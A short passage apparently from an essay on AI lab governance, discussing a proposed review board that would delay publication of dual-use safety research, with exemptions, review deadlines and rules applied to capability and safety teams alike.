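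Wasil and colleagues would let board members decline to review a paper after skimming it, and would set a deadline for reviewing the others. Under their system of delayed publication, a team could also ask for an exemption by showing that the benefits to safety outweighed the danger.

A lab could avoid slowing safety more than capabilities by basing the rules on what research might do, regardless of which team does it. Capability researchers would then need the same approval to train a large model with the detector. Their work would probably fall under the rules more often than safety researchers' work, because it directly aims to make training cheaper and models more powerful. This is the best answer to the objection, but it depends on the lab accepting delays to its most profitable research. The objection would fully apply to a voluntary system that covered only safety teams.

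Reviewers can also let a project's safer use begin first. Safety staff could use the error detector to monitor existing models while reviewers consider whether anyone should train models with it. This would not help projects whose entire safety benefit comes from a new way of training, but the lab could set a shorter review deadline for them, as the US policy does for certain urgent biology projects.
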